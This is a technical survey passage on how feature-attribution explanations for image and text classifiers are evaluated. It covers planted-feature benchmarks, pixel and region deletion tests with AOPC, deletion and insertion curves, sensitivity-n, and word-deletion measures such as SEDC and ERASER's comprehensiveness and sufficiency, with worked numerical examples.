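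The best-known LIME study used the wolf classifier that relied on snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with explanations. Three evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

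| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change could come from having a second look. Still, 13 more people named the right cause, a large increase for a study of this size. The researchers also had good reason to think that snow was the right cause, since they had picked the training photographs to produce this fault. The study shows that people can find a known fault when the explanation points to it. Testing whether LIME reliably points to faults would require many models with known faults.

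### Making sure the model uses the planted feature

Later researchers built tests with many such models, planting a feature in the data and checking whether attributions highlighted it. For the test to be fair, they had to know that the model used the planted feature, which high accuracy alone does not prove. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, examined an earlier data set of dogs and birds in which each animal always appeared against its own kind of background. Its designers had assumed that if a model had high accuracy on the background alone, its explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on these images could do well with only the background, only the animal or both.

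Their solution was to make the original features useless. With two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original features can then expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

which is 50% when r is 0.5. They then add a new feature, such as a watermark, to match the new labels. A model that scores well above p* must be using it. With 200 test images, a model that guessed would score 95% or more less than once in 10⁴³ attempts.

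Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, with random labels and one of five planted changes: a watermark, blur, noise, or a shift in brightness or hue. They kept the 70% of networks that scored above 95%. In these networks, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen in the part of the image that the change affected. SHAP did best of five methods, but when the affected part covered 40% of the image, it placed on average only 69% of the attribution there, compared with 40% for a random heatmap.

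The methods were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. A network may identify one class by its watermark and predict the other class when that watermark is missing, so the empty spot where it would have been is part of the explanation. Even if one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network could use only the top. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attributions anywhere a watermark could appear, whereas earlier benchmarks often accepted only the location of the watermark for the image's class.

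A similar test used beer reviews with random labels. All the articles became "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones, so only the articles revealed the label. The network scored over 97%. Its attention weights control how much each word contributes to its summary of a review, and people often read them as attributions. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

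Random labels guarantee that a model uses something in the planted region, but it may not use all of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images using only the objects at the edge. An attribution that also highlighted the centre would be wrong about the network, even though the centre helped determine the label.

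Zhang and colleagues set their networks' weights by hand. One of the networks finds the most common colour among several coloured patches. For each colour, a small group of neurons outputs 1 if a pixel's red, green and blue values all match and 0 otherwise, and later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel in the patches matters, and pixels of the same colour matter equally. DeepSHAP, a method based on SHAP, highlighted the right pixels but gave some of them positive attributions and gave nearby pixels of almost the same colour negative ones. A failure like this disproves the claim that a method is faithful for every network of that type, but Zhang and colleagues point out that passing does not prove it, because trained networks may behave differently from hand-built ones.

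### Measuring the correct attribution from the model's response

Another approach is to train a model in the usual way and measure how it responds when part of the input is removed. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, generated images of 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They can redraw any bird without one of its parts, showing the background in its place. They also included birds with missing parts in the training data, so the network has already seen such images. When the remaining parts fit several species, the training label assigns them equal probability.

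A part's correct importance is the drop in the network's score when the bird loses that part. Hesse and colleagues ranked the parts by this drop and compared the result with the ranking from each explanation, for 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. All of the methods ranked the parts poorly, though they were better at finding the important ones. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may be unreliable, or that one number per part may be too simple a description of what the network does.

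The second possibility also affects the benchmark, because it treats as correct the same difference that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko computed in 2008. If a bird's beak and wings are each enough to identify the species, both may therefore count as unimportant. A Shapley value could credit both and score lower as a result. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each part separately, though a real network need not. A different score in their benchmark does allow for several sets of parts that are each enough to identify the species.

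*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives a medical example of this problem in text. A model reads a description of a patient who is having continuous seizures and is in shock, with a blood pressure of 68/40. Either condition alone is enough for the model to predict with near certainty that she needs immediate treatment. Removing one word at a time underestimates the second condition, while methods that remove words in combination identify both.

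Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the FunnyBirds approach in 2026 to silhouettes, time series made by tracing the birds' outlines, and tables of numbers. They tested nine methods and found significant limitations. Their time-series classifier was not very accurate, but the test is still valid because the correct answer comes from the classifier's own responses.

For tables, they lower each feature by a hundredth of its range, which avoids choosing a replacement value. The result is close to a gradient, so it measures how sensitive the output is to a feature rather than how much the feature contributed. *XAI-Units* (2025) instead pairs data sets with models whose correct attributions follow from their formulae, usually by comparing each instance with a baseline of zero. The two approaches can rank features differently even for a linear model. In the earlier example with two investments,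 the first contributed more to the predicted capital when compared with zero, but lowering each by the same small amount would rank the second higher. A method that ranks these features correctly in one benchmark would therefore rank them incorrectly in the other.

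## Deleting pixels to test a heatmap, 2013 to 2018

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their image network recognised objects or relied on the surroundings. They slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A plot of these probabilities is called an *occlusion map*, and its values are low where the square hid something important to the prediction. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead.

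An occlusion map applies the 2008 prediction difference to patches of an image, replacing each patch with grey. The map depends on patch size. Ancona and colleagues covered the same photograph with patches of several sizes, and only the larger ones picked out the main subject. A network's response to losing a large patch is not the sum of its responses to losing the small patches inside it.

Zeiler and Fergus also used the square to check their deconvolution method. Deconvolution had linked one of the network's filters to the dog's face, and the filter's output fell when they covered the face. This supported the claim that deconvolution shows what a filter responds to. However, a filter's response may matter little to the prediction. In a photograph of a car, the filter with the highest output responded to text on the bodywork, but the prediction depended most on the wheel.

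*Deletion tests* apply the same check to attributions. They remove features in the order an attribution ranks them and record how the model's output changes. Unlike the tests in the previous section, they don't need a planted feature or a known rule, so they work on ordinary photographs and on networks that someone else has trained.

### Flipping pixels in handwritten digits

Bach and colleagues tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), their method for passing a network's output back to its inputs, on images of handwritten digits. They coded ink as 1 and blank paper as −1, and few pixels had values in between, so multiplying a pixel by −1 swapped ink and blank paper. They computed heatmaps for 1,011 threes and 983 fours, flipped the pixels in various orders, and averaged the network's predictions at each step.

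Flipping the pixels with the highest attributions first made the prediction for the correct digit fall sharply. Starting with the pixels whose attributions were closest to zero made it fall very slowly. The comparison is essential because flipping enough pixels will ruin any digit. The same pattern appeared in averages over all ten digits.

Negative attributions passed a similar test. Bach and colleagues computed heatmaps for the class "8" on images of threes, then flipped the pixels that counted most strongly against an 8. After enough flips, the network classified the threes as eights. Turning fours into nines worked less well. The images came to look like a noisy blob on a stick, and the prediction for "9" rose only moderately.

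Bach and colleagues rejected the simpler test of comparing each heatmap with the outline of the digit, because blank pixels can be evidence too. The gap on the left of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8, and flipping only the blank pixels with high attributions turned threes into eights. Under a test based on outlines, a heatmap that highlighted that gap would score worse. In photographs, a classifier may also use an object's surroundings, such as the sky around an aeroplane.

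Flipping a pixel reverses its evidence rather than just removing it. In a linear model, changing xᵢ to −xᵢ lowers the output by 2wᵢxᵢ, twice the feature's attribution under the basic LRP rule. The digit network was not linear, but it used rectified linear units, for which the basic rule gives gradient × input. The heatmap therefore ranked pixels by a linear estimate of how much flipping each one would lower the output, so the test suited the method well.

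Bach and colleagues acknowledged a mild bias towards their method for a different reason, which was that networks learn digits well and probably recognise them by much the same shapes as people do. The researchers had also trained this network on images with random black and white specks on 10% of the pixels, so scattered flips were closer to its training data than they would be for most networks. The experiment compared LRP's ranking with other orders of flipping but not with any other attribution method.

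Photographs have no equivalent of flipping a pixel between black and white. Bach and colleagues warned that a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur, so each category might need its own kind of mask.

### Replacing regions of photographs

Samek and colleagues extended the test to photographs later in 2015. They call the procedure *region perturbation*:

1. Divide the image into non-overlapping regions of 9 × 9 pixels and rank them by the heatmap.
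2. Replace every pixel in the highest-ranked region with a random colour.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record the score of the class.
4. Repeat with the next region, leaving the earlier replacements in place.

This order is *most relevant first*, or MoRF. A good ranking should make the score fall quickly. The *area over the perturbation curve* (AOPC) measures this as the average drop over all steps:

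$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}f\bigl(x^{(0)}\bigr)-f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr)\right\rangle$$

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, L is the total number of replacements, and the angle brackets denote an average over the images in the data set. The term for k = 0 is always zero, since the image hasn't changed yet.

Samek and colleagues also defined the reverse order, *least relevant first* (LeRF). With a good ranking, the score should stay close to its original value until near the end. The average gap between the curves for the two orders is another measure of the ranking's quality. They used this gap to compare four ways of filling a region, and both random fills gave larger gaps than blurring or a constant colour.

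A model with three features shows how the numbers behave. Suppose that f = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c, that the instance is (1, 1, 1), and that the replacement value is 0. The output starts at 1 and ends at 0 whatever the order, but the path between them differs:

| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---:|
| a, b, c | 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.575 |
| a, c, b | 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0 | 0.550 |
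| b, a, c | 1, 0.7, 0.2, 0 | 0.525 |
| c, a, b | 1, 0.8, 0.3, 0 | 0.475 |
| b, c, a | 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0 | 0.450 |
| c, b, a | 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 0.425 |

The correct order gives drops of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, which average 0.575, the highest score possible for these features. The reverse order scores 0.425, and the average over all six orders is 0.5. An AOPC value therefore means little without the score of a random order for comparison. It also depends on when the test stops, and after a single removal the best possible score here is 0.25.

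AOPC uses only the ranking. Attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 get the same score as attributions of 100, 2 and 1, although the second list badly misstates how much each feature contributes.

### Relevance propagation against two rivals

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with deconvolution and with gradient heatmaps, which they call sensitivity heatmaps. They used 5,040 images each from ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and from SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. They used two existing networks, one for ImageNet and one for both collections of scenes. For each ranking, they replaced the first 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of the random colours. They explained the class the network predicted, so the test needed no correct labels.

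LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, deconvolution came second, and the gradient came last. On SUN397, replacing the gradient's highest-ranked regions lowered the classification score less than replacing regions at random. On MIT Places, whose images had been used to train the same network, the gradient did better than random, at least for the first replacements. Samek and colleagues suggest that the gradient is less meaningful on SUN397 because those images fall outside the range the network had learned.

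The gradient heatmaps probably also scored low because they discarded signs. A region with strong evidence against the class could rank near the top, and removing it would raise the classifier's score for that class. The deconvolution heatmaps had no negative values either. LRP kept the signs and ranked such regions last, so part of its lead may come from keeping signs rather than from how it distributes relevance. A comparison with gradient × input, which also keeps signs, would have helped to separate the two effects.

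All five people who designed this test had also worked on the paper that introduced LRP. They argued that the test gives LRP no artificial advantage, because it assumes only that a good heatmap ranks regions by their relevance to the prediction. This assumption does not depend on LRP's rule that relevance must stay constant from layer to layer. They had also kept LRP's earlier settings instead of tuning them, and used other researchers' networks unmodified. They thought the set-up slightly disfavoured LRP, because LRP treats a score of zero as neutral, while the neutral score may be above zero in a network that chooses among many classes.

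The reply is correct about the conservation rule, since AOPC uses only the heatmap's ranking of regions. However, the test measures how well a method finds the regions that support the current score. LRP is designed to find those regions, while the gradient addresses what Samek and colleagues themselves call "a slightly different problem". The results are good evidence for preferring LRP to these two rivals for explaining the current score, but they don't show that the gradient is wrong about the effect of small changes.

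Samek and colleagues also compared the heatmaps' file sizes, reasoning that a good heatmap highlights only the relevant regions. LRP's PNG files were the smallest on SUN397, averaging 154 kilobytes, compared with 166 for deconvolution and 183 for the gradient. But a blank heatmap would compress even better, so file size measures simplicity rather than faithfulness.

They also tracked a network as it trained on small colour images and found that the AOPC of its heatmaps tended to rise with its accuracy. They hoped AOPC might help to judge networks when no labels are available. The link also makes it unfair to compare two attribution methods using AOPC scores from different networks, because some of the difference may come from the networks.

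Samek and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had raised the question of how to evaluate heatmaps objectively. The LRP paper had raised it two months earlier and offered pixel flipping as a starting point. Seven years earlier, in 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had already addressed the broader question of how to evaluate explanations by measuring the accuracy of their attributions. Region perturbation added a way to compare explanations of photographs without knowing the correct attributions.

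Researchers soon used such tests to choose between versions of a single method. In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) computed LRP heatmaps for many slightly different copies of a network and took a low percentile of each pixel's attributions, keeping only the pixels that nearly all the copies treated as relevant. In pixel-flipping tests on digits and photographs, the resulting heatmaps identified the most relevant pixels better than standard LRP did.

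AOPC is also used beyond images. *Quantifying Cross-Attention Interaction in Transformers for Interpreting TCR-pMHC Binding* (2025) applies it to a network that predicts whether an immune cell's receptor will bind to a protein fragment. On one data set, three methods for explaining the fragment's role scored 0.014, 0.013 and 0.012. As in the three-feature example, it is hard to judge how large these differences are without knowing the range that random and reversed orders would give.

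### The smallest region that matters

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used deletion to produce explanations. They searched directly for the smallest region whose removal makes the score drop significantly, instead of ranking the pixels and then testing the ranking. They called this the *deletion game*. The *preservation game* is a search for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is removed.

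Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, call the two results the *smallest destroying region* and the *smallest sufficient region*. In a photograph of several seals, a tiny sufficient region containing parts of one seal's face, including the whiskers, was enough for the classifier to predict "seal" with over 90% confidence. The destroying region was much larger because it had to include the evidence from all the seals.

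The expression (1 OR 1) from earlier has the same structure, since either value alone keeps the result at 1 and both must be removed to change it. In (1 AND 1), removing either value changes the result, so both are needed to keep it at 1. Most photographs may be closer to (1 AND 1). *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the deletion game generally highlights fewer pixels than the preservation game, because destroying the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than maintaining it. Neither game's region alone describes both kinds of photograph well, and Dabkowski and Gal looked for regions that do well on both criteria.

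They found that searching for a separate mask for each image was slow and could exploit quirks of the classifier, since a carefully shaped mask can destroy the prediction with changes that people barely notice. They therefore trained a second network to draw masks for any image, and it could process more than 100 images a second.

To score a heatmap, they avoided masks altogether. They cut out the smallest rectangle that contained the whole highlighted region, stretched it to the classifier's input size, and computed

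$$s(a,p)=\log\bigl(\max(a,\,0.05)\bigr)-\log(p)$$

where a is the rectangle's share of the image and p is the probability of the class for the cropped image. Lower scores are better. If a quarter of the image gives a probability of 0.8, the score is −1.16, while the whole image with the same probability scores 0.22. The minimum of 0.05 stops very small crops from earning extreme scores.

On ImageNet photographs, with a network called GoogLeNet as the classifier, the average scores were:

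| Source of the rectangle | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Outlines drawn by people | 0.284 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masks | 0.318 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.415 |
| Gradient | 0.451 |
| Box in the centre of the image | 0.645 |
| Whole image | 1.366 |

The new method did best among the three attribution methods, but boxes that people had drawn around the objects did better. Dabkowski and Gal took how close their masks came to the human boxes as evidence that the masks were easy to interpret. However, the measure favours compact regions around an object. If a network relied on two small details in opposite corners, a heatmap that highlighted exactly those details would produce a rectangle as large as the image and get the same score as no explanation at all.

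### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) built on the deletion game to define two scores that later papers often report together. The *deletion* score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed, where pixels are set to zero starting with the most relevant. Lower is better. The *insertion* score is the area under the corresponding curve when the original pixels are restored in the same order to a blurred copy of the image. A good ranking should raise the probability quickly, so higher is better.

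Petsiuk and colleagues found that pixels restored to a plain background can form misleading shapes, such as an oval that the network classifies as a balloon. A blurred background has fewer sharp edges, so the insertion score starts from one. Blurring is less suitable for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings.

In the three-feature example, removing a, b and c in that order gives outputs of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the area under the curve is 0.4. Restoring them in the same order gives 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, with an area of 0.6. The two areas add up to 1 for every order because, in an additive model, restoring a feature raises the output by as much as removing it lowers the output. In such a model, the insertion score adds no information if both tests use the same replacement value.

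Interactions between features break this link. For (1 OR 1), the outputs are 1, 1 and 0 during deletion and 0, 1 and 1 during insertion, so both areas are 0.75, which is a poor deletion score but a good insertion score. For (1 AND 1), both areas are 0.25, which is a good deletion score but a poor insertion score. Every ranking of the features gets the same result in these cases, so the scores reflect how the model combines its features.

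Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the scores along with a new attribution method, also called RISE. It covers an image with thousands of random masks and records the class probability for each masked copy. A pixel's attribution is, in effect, the average probability over the copies in which it stays visible, although Covert and colleagues note that this description leaves out the smoothing of the masks' edges. The evaluation compared RISE with LIME, a sliding grey window like Zeiler and Fergus's, and Grad-CAM, which combines the outputs of a network's filters according to their gradients. It used ImageNet photographs and two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16:

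| Score and network | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM | Sliding window |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deletion, ResNet50 | 0.1076 | 0.1217 | 0.1232 | 0.1421 |
| Deletion, VGG16 | 0.0980 | 0.1014 | 0.1087 | 0.1158 |
| Insertion, ResNet50 | 0.7267 | 0.6940 | 0.6766 | 0.6618 |
| Insertion, VGG16 | 0.6663 | 0.6167 | 0.6149 | 0.5917 |

RISE had the best score in every row, so this was another test in which the designers' own method won. Its lead was clear in insertion, but in deletion on VGG16 it beat LIME by only 0.0034, and its own score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 across runs. RISE also computes its attributions by dimming pixels to zero, the same replacement value that the deletion score uses, so the deletion results are little evidence that zero was a good choice for the explanation. The insertion test is more independent because it starts from a blurred image.

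Petsiuk and colleagues preferred these scores to comparisons with human outlines for the same reason as Bach and colleagues: a network may identify a car by the road beneath it. The deletion and insertion scores avoid that problem, but they also depend on properties of a heatmap that have little to do with which object it highlights. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) found that blurring a heatmap improved its insertion score and worsened its deletion score. Scattered single pixels can quickly disrupt a prediction, whereas a network probably needs connected areas to recognise an object as it reappears.

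### Checking the sums as well as the ranking

Ancona and colleagues found a case where the method that won a deletion test depended on when the test stopped. They used integrated gradients and a method that sets one pixel at a time to zero to explain why a network recognised a handwritten 0. Only integrated gradients highlighted the empty space in the middle of the digit. Someone might prefer it for that reason, since an empty centre is a sensible reason to see a 0.

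Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels in the order each method ranked them. At first, the ranking made by removing pixels one at a time caused the larger change in the model's output, but integrated gradients had overtaken it after about 20 pixels. They concluded that the two methods suit different problems. Removing pixels one at a time measures the effect of each pixel alone, while integrated gradients better captures the combined effect of many. For example, altering one pixel in the middle of a 0 may hardly matter, but altering many can change the prediction.

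To study this systematically, they defined *sensitivity-n*. An attribution R satisfies it if, for every set S of n features, the attributions add up to the change in the output when all the features in S are set to zero:

$$\sum_{i\in S}R_i=f(x)-f\bigl(x_{[x_S=0]}\bigr)\qquad\text{for every } S \text{ with } |S|=n$$

When n is 1, this describes the method that removes single features. When n is the total number of features, it is the completeness property of integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. In the three-feature example, the attributions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 satisfy the condition for every n. For example, removing a and c lowers the output by 0.7, the sum of their attributions.

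No attribution can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n on (1 OR 1), because one number per feature cannot describe how features interact. Removing either value alone changes nothing, so sensitivity-1 requires both attributions to be zero. But removing both lowers the result by 1, so sensitivity-2 requires them to add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied satisfy the property for all n only if the model behaves linearly.

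They therefore measured how close each method came. For each value of n, from 1 to about 80% of the features, they drew 100 random sets of n features, summed the attributions in each set, and computed the correlation between these sums and the changes in the output. They averaged the results over a thousand instances from each data set. Unlike AOPC, this measure takes the sizes of the attributions into account, although doubling all the attributions would not change the correlation. It also gives low-ranked features the same chance of selection as high-ranked ones, whereas Samek and colleagues stopped after the first 100 regions.

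The single-pixel method had a perfect correlation at n = 1, by definition, but the correlation fell steadily as n grew. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP worked better for the joint effects of many features, although LRP failed on networks with certain activation functions. On a large network for photographs, all the gradient-based methods poorly predicted whether removing pixels would raise or lower the score. On a very shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods gave similar results, with correlations close to 1 for almost every n, because the network was nearly linear.

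By 2021, researchers were using sensitivity-n alongside deletion and insertion curves as standard tests. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) observe in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that integrated gradients and DeepSHAP score relatively low on such tests despite their solid theoretical basis. The axioms behind these methods allow this. Completeness fixes the sum of all the attributions, but it does not determine the sum for a smaller set of features or which features should rank first.

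## Deleting words to test a text explanation, 2014 to 2026

Unlike a patch of a photograph, a word can be deleted from a document without putting anything in its place. Many text classifiers represent a document as a list of word counts, often weighted so that rare words count for more. Deleting every occurrence of a word sets its count to zero, as in any document that never contained the word. In 2014, Martens and Provost's *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* introduced a new kind of explanation based on such deletions.

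### The smallest set of words that changes the class

Their main example was a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages with adult content. Staff at the firm that runs it may have to explain to a customer why it flagged a page. An attribution with a number for every word would be too long to read, and even its highest entries would not show which combination of words decided the matter. Martens and Provost therefore defined an explanation as a set of words E in a document D that satisfies two conditions:

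$$C(D\setminus E)\neq C(D),\qquad C(D\setminus E')=C(D)\ \text{ for every smaller set } E'\subset E$$

Here C is the classifier's decision and D∖E is the document without the words in E. Removing all of E changes the class, but removing only part of it does not. E resembles the smallest destroying region of a photograph, but a document can have several such sets, so someone who sees only one may have an incomplete explanation.

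A document of ordinary length has too many combinations of words to try them all. The search procedure, called SEDC, works as follows:

1. Remove each word on its own and record the new class and score. A word that changes the class is an explanation.
2. Of the combinations that have not changed the class, take the one that lowered the score most, and try adding each of the remaining words to it.
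3. Record any combination that changes the class, and skip larger combinations that contain it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a fixed number of times.

With a linear classifier, the first explanation the search finds is as short as possible, because each word contributes a fixed amount to the score and removing the largest contributions first crosses the threshold in the fewest steps. This is not guaranteed with a nonlinear classifier. If two words are each enough for the prediction, removing either alone may hardly change the score, so the search has little information about which words to remove.

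Martens and Provost tested SEDC on data from an advertising-safety firm, with 25,706 pages and 73,730 different words. One page scored 0.895, and any score above zero counts as adult content. Removing "searches", "nude", "domain" and "adult" lowered the score to −0.011, which changed the class. Removing another set of six words, three of which were also in the first set, changed the class too.

With a limit of 30 words, SEDC explained 84% of the pages that a linear classifier had flagged, and the shortest explanations averaged 15 words. A list of the model's highest-weighted words needed more than 2,000 entries to cover even half of the pages. SEDC explained 90% of the wrongly flagged pages but only 76% of the correctly flagged ones, probably because pages that really had adult content often contained so much evidence of it that deleting 30 words didn't change the classification.

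These explanations always pass a deletion test, because each one is a set of words whose deletion changed the classification. They can still look wrong, as when "welcome" seemed an odd sign of adult content until Martens and Provost realised that many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

### Deleting words in order of relevance

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) adapted the pixel-deletion tests to words in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*. They compared layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which three of the five had helped to develop, with squared gradients and random deletion. Their network sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics with 80% accuracy. It represented each word as 300 numbers, and they deleted a word by setting all 300 to zero. The network also received zeros for words outside its vocabulary, so this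 replacement value was not entirely new to it.

The researchers used the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words. In posts the network had classified correctly, they deleted words in order of their attribution for the true topic, starting with the highest. Accuracy fell fastest with LRP's ranking, more slowly with the gradient's, and slowest with random deletion.

The reverse test used posts that the network had misclassified. Arras and colleagues again computed attributions for the true topic, but deleted the words with the lowest attributions first. If those words were evidence against the true topic, removing them should correct the prediction. Accuracy on these posts starts at zero, so even arbitrary deletions will correct a few predictions by chance. Deleting words in random order gives a baseline for this effect.

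Deleting words by LRP's ranking corrected the most predictions, while using the gradient's ranking corrected fewer than random deletion did. Squared gradients are never negative, so deleting the words they rank lowest changes almost nothing. In one post about space travel, the word "ride" had a strongly negative LRP score for every topic examined except motorcycles, whereas its gradient score could only show mild relevance. The reverse test is good evidence that LRP can find words that count against a topic. It is weaker evidence for LRP's particular rules because, as in the image tests, no rival method gave signed scores.

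Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) added a third test in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* For misclassified posts, they deleted the words that most supported the wrong topic the network had predicted. Accuracy again rose most with LRP. They also compared networks whose filters covered one, two or three neighbouring words. Deleting relevant words from correctly classified posts lowered accuracy more when the filters covered two or three words, presumably because each deletion also obscured the meaning of the words beside it.

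The results were similar for a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences from film reviews. LRP did best in both directions, and the gradient was again worse than random in the reverse test. A version of LRP that conserved total relevance did slightly worse than one that let the network's biases absorb some of it.

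Negation makes such tests harder to interpret. One reviewer wrote of a film that "it's not horrible, just horribly mediocre". Deleting "not" leaves a sentence that calls the film horrible, so the change in the output partly reflects a statement the reviewer never made.

### Words that mislead a model

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used deletion to find words that cause errors. They measured how much the loss, S = −log P(correct class), changes when a word w disappears:

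$$I(w)=\text{average of }\ \frac{S_{\text{without }w}-S}{S}$$

The score is an average over the test examples that contain the word. It is positive if the model does worse without the word and negative if it does better. The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the reported scores follow the convention described here.

The most misleading word for one of Li and colleagues' sentiment models was "revelatory", in a negative review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Its score was −0.90, meaning that removing it cut the loss by 90%. If the model had given the correct class a probability of 10%, removing the word would have raised it to 79%. Another misleading word was "skip", in a review that told readers to skip work to see the film. Li and colleagues found several such patterns, including praise inside a concession and words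 that describe the plot rather than the film's quality.

Dividing by the original loss makes the score larger when the original prediction was confident. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.35 scores about 103, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.35 scores about 1. The word "greatest" scored 9.5 in Li and colleagues' most accurate model and 0.7 in their least accurate one. They took such differences to mean that the better model focuses more on sentiment, but part of the gap could come from that model's greater confidence.

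Li and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the class, the problem Martens and Provost had posed. They trained a second model to decide which words to delete from hotel reviews, rather than searching each review separately. The model received a reward of 1 divided by the number of deleted words if the class changed, and nothing otherwise, with a penalty for scattered deletions. One of their two classifiers changed its decision after fewer deletions than the other. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that it was easier to interpret, although a decision that a few deletions can overturn may also just be fragile.

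### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

By the end of the decade, researchers were testing text explanations on different data sets with different measures. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven data sets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support each answer. They call such a selection of text a *rationale*, and proposed two measures of whether a model relies on it. If m(x) is the probability of the predicted class for text x, and r is the rationale, then

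$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the rationale is deleted, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better, despite the name.

Suppose a model gives "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the rationale is "superb". If deleting that word lowers the probability to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If keeping only that word gives 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05, and both scores are good. If the sentence instead ended "superb and moving", deleting "superb" might lower the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.02, although "superb" would still be sufficient. The low score would correctly indicate that the rationale left out other evidence, but it wouldn't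 mean that the model ignored "superb".

To score an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as successive rationales and average the results, as AOPC does for image regions. These are their scores for film reviews, for claims checked against source texts (FEVER), and for pairs of sentences in which one may follow from or contradict the other (e-SNLI):

| Ranking | Reviews: comp. | Reviews: suff. | FEVER: comp. | FEVER: suff. | e-SNLI: comp. | e-SNLI: suff. |
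|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME scored best on comprehensiveness on six of the seven data sets. However, this test may favour LIME because LIME also works by deleting words, and the same is true of the test its developers ran with simulated users. Attention weights matched the words people had marked in the film reviews better than LIME did, but scored worse on comprehensiveness, which suggests that they were more plausible and less faithful.

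On FEVER, attention's sufficiency of 0.122 looks respectable until one sees that random words score the same. On e-SNLI, attention was worse than random.

### Confident predictions from meaningless fragments

A year before ERASER, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found a reason to be wary of sufficiency. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, they used a method they call *input reduction*, which repeatedly removes the least important word from an input and stops before the prediction changes. The remaining words should be the ones that matter most.

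One model answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" using a paragraph that said Nikola Tesla had spent John Jacob Astor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments. After input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Such fragments were typical. Feng and colleagues shortened the questions in that task (SQuAD), the second sentence of each pair in an inference task (SNLI), and questions about photographs (VQA), leaving the paragraph, first sentence or photograph intact. The shortest fragments averaged 2.3, 1.5 and 2.3 words respectively. Crowd workers' scores fell from 81 to 32 on SQuAD and from 76 to 41 on VQA when they were given the fragments instead of the full questions. On most tasks, they showed little preference between these fragments and random ones of the same length.

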